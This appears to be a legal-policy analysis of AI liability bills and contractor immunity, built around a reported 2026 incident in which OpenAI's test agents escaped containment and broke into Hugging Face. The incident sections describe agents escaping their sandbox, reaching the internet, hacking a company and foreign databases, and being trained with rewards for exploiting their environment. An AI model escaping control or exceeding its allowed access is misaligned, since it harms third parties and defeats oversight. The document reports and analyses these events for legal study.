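If those evaluators found that a model met federal safety standards and it later hurt someone, the developer would probably argue in court that a jury should not second-guess the government's decision. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating that passing the tests is not a defense.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it began as the part of the Great American AI Act on overseeing frontier developers, and Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced that part as a separate bill on July 23. Hashim and colleagues note that it would not preempt stronger state laws, and neither would the SAFE AI Act or Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a model's release.

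Two other proposals concern AI agents, models that can act on computer systems with little supervision. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Victims might still have an ordinary negligence claim if they could prove the developer was careless.

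A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It includes both criminal and civil liability and covers companies that operate AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove the need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm while leaving existing claims in place.

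*Boyle* lets contractors escape liability under state tort law, and developers doing government work could argue that the same defense should apply to the federal claims the AI LEAD Act would create. The Fifth Circuit accepted the defense in principle under the federal statute on deaths at sea, in the suit over the divers on the *Grayback*. A court might do the same under the AI LEAD Act unless Congress expressly ruled the defense out.

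### The argument for a shield

The idea of a race suggests an argument for immunity, though the official documents do not make it in full. Suppose an American and a Chinese company are both building a tool that finds weaknesses in power grids. The American company could spend three months and $10 million on tests that would prevent $40 million of expected injuries to outsiders. If it might have to pay for those injuries, it will run the tests. If the Chinese company never has to pay, it may skip them and finish first, and China could then attack American power grids before the United States had a tool to defend them.

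Limits on insurance add to the problem. If the tool had a tiny chance of causing a $50 billion blackout, no insurer would cover the full loss, and the company might turn down the contract.

Chinese developers face some liability too. China's Civil Code allows suits over negligence and defective products, although suing a state-favored company may be difficult. A Chinese developer that sells its model in the United States is also subject to American tort law, but damages would be hard to collect. The AI LEAD Act would help a little by barring foreign developers from the American market unless they appointed an agent to receive lawsuits.

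Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes how liability gives companies an incentive to fix risks before release. Immunity would also remove that incentive, at a time when companies are already in a hurry. In the power-grid example, an immune developer saves $10 million by skipping the tests, and outsiders lose $40 million. Skipping them could still be the right choice if a three-month delay for testing would cost the country more than $30 million, the net benefit of the tests. But an immune developer would have the same reason to skip them if the delay cost the country nothing.

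Secrecy makes that incentive more important. Customers, journalists and outside researchers can often find flaws in a public chatbot, but they cannot test a model on a classified network. Officials can, but the August 1, 2026, deadline for the government's classified testing process passed without a publicly confirmed framework, leaving outsiders little assurance about how officials would test. Tort law is a weak substitute because the state secrets privilege may keep evidence from a jury, but a shield would block even the cases that victims could prove from public records.

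The government could address the concern about supply by indemnifying the developer, as it did for nuclear contractors. In the power-grid example, if the company skipped the tests, the work could start immediately and the victims would keep their claims, but the government would expect to pay the $40 million. The government could make the developer pay the first $10 million of any loss, so that it still had some reason to be careful. For a disaster as large as a $50 billion blackout, Congress would have to decide how much the public should pay.

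An indemnity would also make officials decide how much money the time saved is worth. If they would not pay $40 million for injuries to get the tool three months sooner, they may value that time less than the argument for immunity assumes.

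## One accident under each rule: the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes, so the rules that protect government contractors should not help it. If a federal agency had been involved, the same accident might have cost OpenAI nothing, depending on what the agency had ordered.

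### The break-in and the lawsuits

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the danger had passed and the FBI had learned of it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

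OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In late May, a team inside the company saw models in testing reach the internet, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. These facts come from OpenAI's own technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes. In a negligence case, they would be strong evidence that the break-in was foreseeable.

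Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million in computing power instead of suing. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

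California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

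Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he challenges. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and judges have some freedom in counting violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were one violation, but $2.5 billion if each of a million Californians who read a misleading promise counted separately. The complaint's title does not mention damages, so Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit to recover its losses.

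OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. In his reported statement, he does not claim that a government agency ordered the test. His reply would be an incomplete defense, because common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

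OpenAI has tried a broader defense in a private suit by a plaintiff concerned about AI's effects on Hawaii. It argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's account in Scientific American, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That argument would be weak against California. Courts have left some disputes over military contractors to the other branches when the military directly controlled the work, but OpenAI controlled this test.

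Another suit, filed on September 29, addresses whether OpenAI can blame the agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued under California's unfair competition and computer crime laws and asked for an injunction against further break-ins (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on a state law, in force since January 1, that prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The state law bars only that argument, and a state could not abolish a federal contractor defense anyway.

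### Why Pentagon contracts would not cover the test

By July 2026, OpenAI had a Pentagon prototype award and an agreement to supply models for classified networks. Neither should protect it here, because each contractor defense requires a link between the government and the conduct that caused the injury. A caterer with a contract to feed soldiers is still liable if it poisons guests at a wedding. No public account describes an agency ordering OpenAI's test, and Bonta blames OpenAI's own decision to run it.

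OpenAI could point out that the Pentagon may later use models that the test helped to improve. After the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, a company might cite that connection to try to move a case to federal court, but even that argument would be weak. Chevron's predecessor was filling military fuel orders at the time, whereas OpenAI was testing experimental models with uses far beyond the military. The judge in the 3M earplug case also refused to treat design work that came before any contract as work for the government.

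The outcome should be the same even if OpenAI had planned to show its test results to federal evaluators under the voluntary process that President Trump created in June. A company that volunteers its models for review still decides how to run its own tests safely.

### Who would pay for $10 billion in losses

Suppose a similar break-in spreads through Hugging Face's customers and causes $10 billion in losses, 100 times what Delangue asked for. The developer was careless, and the victims can prove it. The developer has $500 million of insurance that covers the accident, and enough money to pay the rest itself. Tort law compensates all the types of loss involved. The amounts below are in billions of dollars and exclude legal fees. They are reasoned estimates of how the current rules would apply, not court rulings.

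| Version of the test | Rule that decides who pays | Developer | Insurer | Treasury | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own test | Ordinary tort law | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency commissions it in general terms | *Yearsley*; defense fails | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Military specifies the risky features after a warning | *Boyle*; defense succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rated order, likely result | Section 707 does not cover the carelessness | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
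| Rated order, broadest reading | Section 707 bars the claims | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Government laboratory, law like the 1984 testing law | Substitution, then the discretionary-function exception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Government laboratory, law like Price-Anderson | Full indemnity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Classified test, suit continues | *Yearsley*; defense fails | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Classified test, court dismisses the suit | State secrets privilege | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

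The ability to pay matters most in the rows where the developer loses. If the developer could raise only $4 billion beyond its insurance, the victims would bear $5.5 billion in losses even though they had won.

Recovery also depends on the type of loss. In 2019, the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. A shop that closes for a week because its software supplier is offline might be unable to sue for the same reason. If $6 billion of the $10 billion were losses of this kind, the victims might bear them under ordinary tort law, even without immunity. It is less clear how courts would treat a company whose own data the agents had destroyed.

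### An agency commissions the test

Suppose an agency hires the developer to test how well its model detects software weaknesses and to report by August. The developer chooses the test environment, the monitoring and the response to alarms. The *Yearsley* defense, which covers what the government validly authorized and directed, should fail because the agency ordered a result and the developer chose the disputed methods. A judge rejected GEO Group's defense before trial for the same reason.

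KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to break into another company. A general contract would not authorize the developer to break into another company either. The developer could also have contained the agents while doing everything the agency asked, and that kind of freedom counted against Fluor in *Hencely*.

The main doubt is what officials knew as the work went on. If the developer had told them in May that agents were reaching the internet, and the officials had replied in writing that it should continue, the developer could claim to have followed their decision. If the reply had been vague, such as "proceed as planned", the parties would argue over whether the officials had approved the risk or only the schedule.

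Shared blame would not necessarily reduce what the developer owes, because California law can make one wrongdoer pay for all of a victim's economic loss. The developer could ask the United States to contribute, but the government would answer that its supervision was a protected policy choice.

### The agency writes the specification

Now suppose the Defense Department orders the test for a military cyber system and decides the details itself, requiring the developer to switch off the model's safeguards, run 1,000 agents at once and leave a connection to the internet open. The developer discloses the May and June incidents and recommends closing the connection. Officials refuse in writing because they want realistic results.

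If the victims blame the open connection, the developer has a good defense under *Boyle*, which protects a supplier that followed a precise, government-approved design and disclosed the dangers it knew about. The United States would probably be protected too, because its officials weighed realism against safety. The victims would then bear the whole $10 billion, even though both the developer and the government knew about the danger.

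They would have stronger claims for harm caused by anything the specification did not dictate. Suppose the specification required staff to review alarms within an hour, and the developer ignored one for two days. If a timely review would have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, the developer should be liable, because the officials accepted the risk of an open connection that someone was monitoring.

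The main doubt is whether *Boyle* applies to a test, because courts disagree about whether the defense covers services. The Ninth Circuit has also generally limited it to military equipment, so if a civilian agency such as the Commerce Department wrote the same specification, a federal court in California might well reject the defense and leave the developer and its insurer to pay.

Victims might also try to recover from the Treasury by arguing that the government had taken their property. The Constitution requires compensation for a taking, and the exceptions in the FTCA do not apply to such claims. But courts normally require that the government intended to invade the property, or that the invasion was the direct, natural or probable result of what it authorized. The developer's written warnings would help the victims meet this test, but the claim would still be difficult because most accidents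 are not takings.

### The test is under a rated order

If the Pentagon issued the same general contract as a rated order, the developer would have to accept it and put it ahead of other work. Section 707 protects those who comply with such orders from "damages or penalties", but courts have not settled whether it covers injuries to outsiders. It would probably not protect this developer, because nothing in the order to run a test required the developer to let the agents escape.

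The main doubt is how literally a court would read "directly or indirectly" in the statute. Without the order, there would have been no test and no break-in. If a court found that connection sufficient, the victims would bear the full loss, and the developer would have gained $10 billion of protection from a priority rating that included no instructions on how to run the test.

A very short deadline would help the developer, as it would under an order to retrain a model. But in the real incident, OpenAI had several weeks between the first warning and the break-in. Even if an order allowed only three days, the victims could argue that closing the connection would have taken an hour, or that the developer could have told the Pentagon it could not meet the deadline safely.

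Section 707 would help the developer less against Bonta than against Hugging Face. The word "penalties" might cover the civil penalties he wants, but an order to make future tests safer is neither damages nor a penalty. The developer would need another argument against that request, such as that it conflicted with the government's order.

### A government laboratory run by the company

The government has long owned nuclear weapons laboratories and hired contractors to run them. Suppose Congress sets up an AI laboratory the same way and copies the 1984 law on atomic tests, so that the victims can sue only the United States, under the FTCA.

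The outcome then depends on how detailed the laboratory's rules were. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A company's policies do not bind the government, but a federal laboratory could have similar rules that were binding. If a rule required staff to cut the connection as soon as an agent reached the internet, and they left it open, the discretionary-function exception would not apply because the rule gave them no choice. The Treasury would owe $10 billion, or roughly $75 per American household. If the rule instead told the director to balance safety against progress, the government would probably owe nothing. Since the nuclear tests had flexible rules of that kind, the table assumes that the victims would lose.

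Victims in other countries would do worse. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases that held health information. The FTCA excludes injuries suffered abroad, even if the careless act took place in the United States. Substitution would therefore leave those victims without an American tort claim unless Congress wrote a special rule for them.

If Congress instead copied Price-Anderson's arrangement for Energy Department contractors, victims could sue the company and the government would pay. The $10 billion loss would fit under a cap as high as the current nuclear one of $16.6 billion. The main doubt would be which losses the law covered, because a statute about damage from "loss of control" might not cover agents that did what the staff had asked but did it illegally.

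Without a new law of either kind, a company running such a laboratory would have to rely on an ordinary contractor defense or an indemnity in its contract.

### A classified test

Suppose instead that the agency commissions the test in general terms but classifies the contract, the model's abilities and the test records. Classification alone gives the developer no defense. The government would have to claim the state secrets privilege, and a judge would have to decide whether the suit could continue without the protected evidence.

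Hugging Face would have more evidence of its own than most people injured by secret work. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, so it could describe what happened on its computers without using the agency's files. It would have more trouble proving which company had run the agents and what precautions that company had neglected. If the developer had already acknowledged the accident, as OpenAI did on July 21, the acknowledgment would identify the company.

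The two outcomes are about equally likely, so the table gives both. The suit would probably continue if it concerned an alarm that Hugging Face sent to the developer and nobody answered, but it would probably end if the jury had to learn why the agency wanted the agents to have internet access. The main doubt is whether a judge would trust the two sides to try the case on public evidence without revealing the rest. If agents had also entered a foreign government's database, officials would have another reason to claim the privilege, because a trial could confirm an embarrassing intrusion by an American contractor.

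### Claims that remain outside American immunity

Foreign courts do not have to apply *Boyle* or section 707. British Columbia has already sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A foreign government whose database an agent entered could also sue in its own courts. The developer might claim to share the United States' immunity as a foreign state, but American courts have rejected that kind of argument from a foreign contractor. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit held that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, could not claim immunity for hacking WhatsApp users on the ground that it had acted for foreign governments.

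The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some suits there easier. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Injured people will have to prove a defect, their damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. A company that refuses to disclose evidence when a court orders it to also risks a presumption that its product was defective.

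The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it came too late for the July break-in and only individuals can claim under it. They can recover for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data they use only for professional purposes. If a developer released an agent in Europe in 2027 and it deleted a French family's photographs, the family would have a good claim. If an experimental agent escaped from a laboratory in California and did the same thing, the developer could argue that it had never put that agent on the European market or into service there. The family might then have to prove carelessness under French law.

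European regulation may have a similar gap, since The Next Web reports that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in.

The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if legal requirements caused the defect. A developer might invoke this defense for a feature the Pentagon specified, but a contract the developer chose to sign is not a legal requirement in the ordinary sense. A rated order would give it a better argument, though a European court might doubt that an American military order can reduce a European victim's rights.

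A foreign judgment is worth most if the developer has money in the country where the court issued it. To collect in the United States, the victim would normally need an American court to recognize the judgment. Many states let courts refuse recognition if the judgment offends public policy, and a developer could argue that paying it would undo a federal protection.

Contract claims survive too, because *Boyle* displaces duties that state tort law imposes, not promises that a company chose to make. A bank whose AI provider promised to keep its data secure could sue for breach of contract if an escaped agent leaked the data. But contracts often limit what a customer can recover. If the limit were one year's fees of $20 million, the bank could recover at most that amount of a $300 million loss under the contract.

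The government can also sue a contractor that lied to it. Under the False Claims Act, it can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Suppose an agency pays $20 million for a test after the developer assures it that the agents cannot reach the internet. If the developer knew they had already done so, and the whole $20 million counts as the government's loss, the developer could owe $60 million before penalties. Most of the money would go to the Treasury, some to any insider who brought the suit, and none to Hugging Face. An agency's approval of the test would not defeat Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public either, unless the agency had also dictated what OpenAI told the public.

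Criminal charges are also possible, but the main federal hacking law requires intent, so prosecutors would have to show more than a badly supervised test. Their case would be much stronger with evidence that a manager saw agents attacking Hugging Face and let them continue. California's rule against blaming an autonomous AI refers to harm to a "plaintiff", which suggests that it applies only in civil suits.

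Government involvement could provide some protection here. The federal hacking law exempts lawfully authorized activity by American intelligence agencies, and a contractor on a classified project might invoke that exemption. A president could also pardon the developer's employees for federal crimes, but not for crimes under California law.
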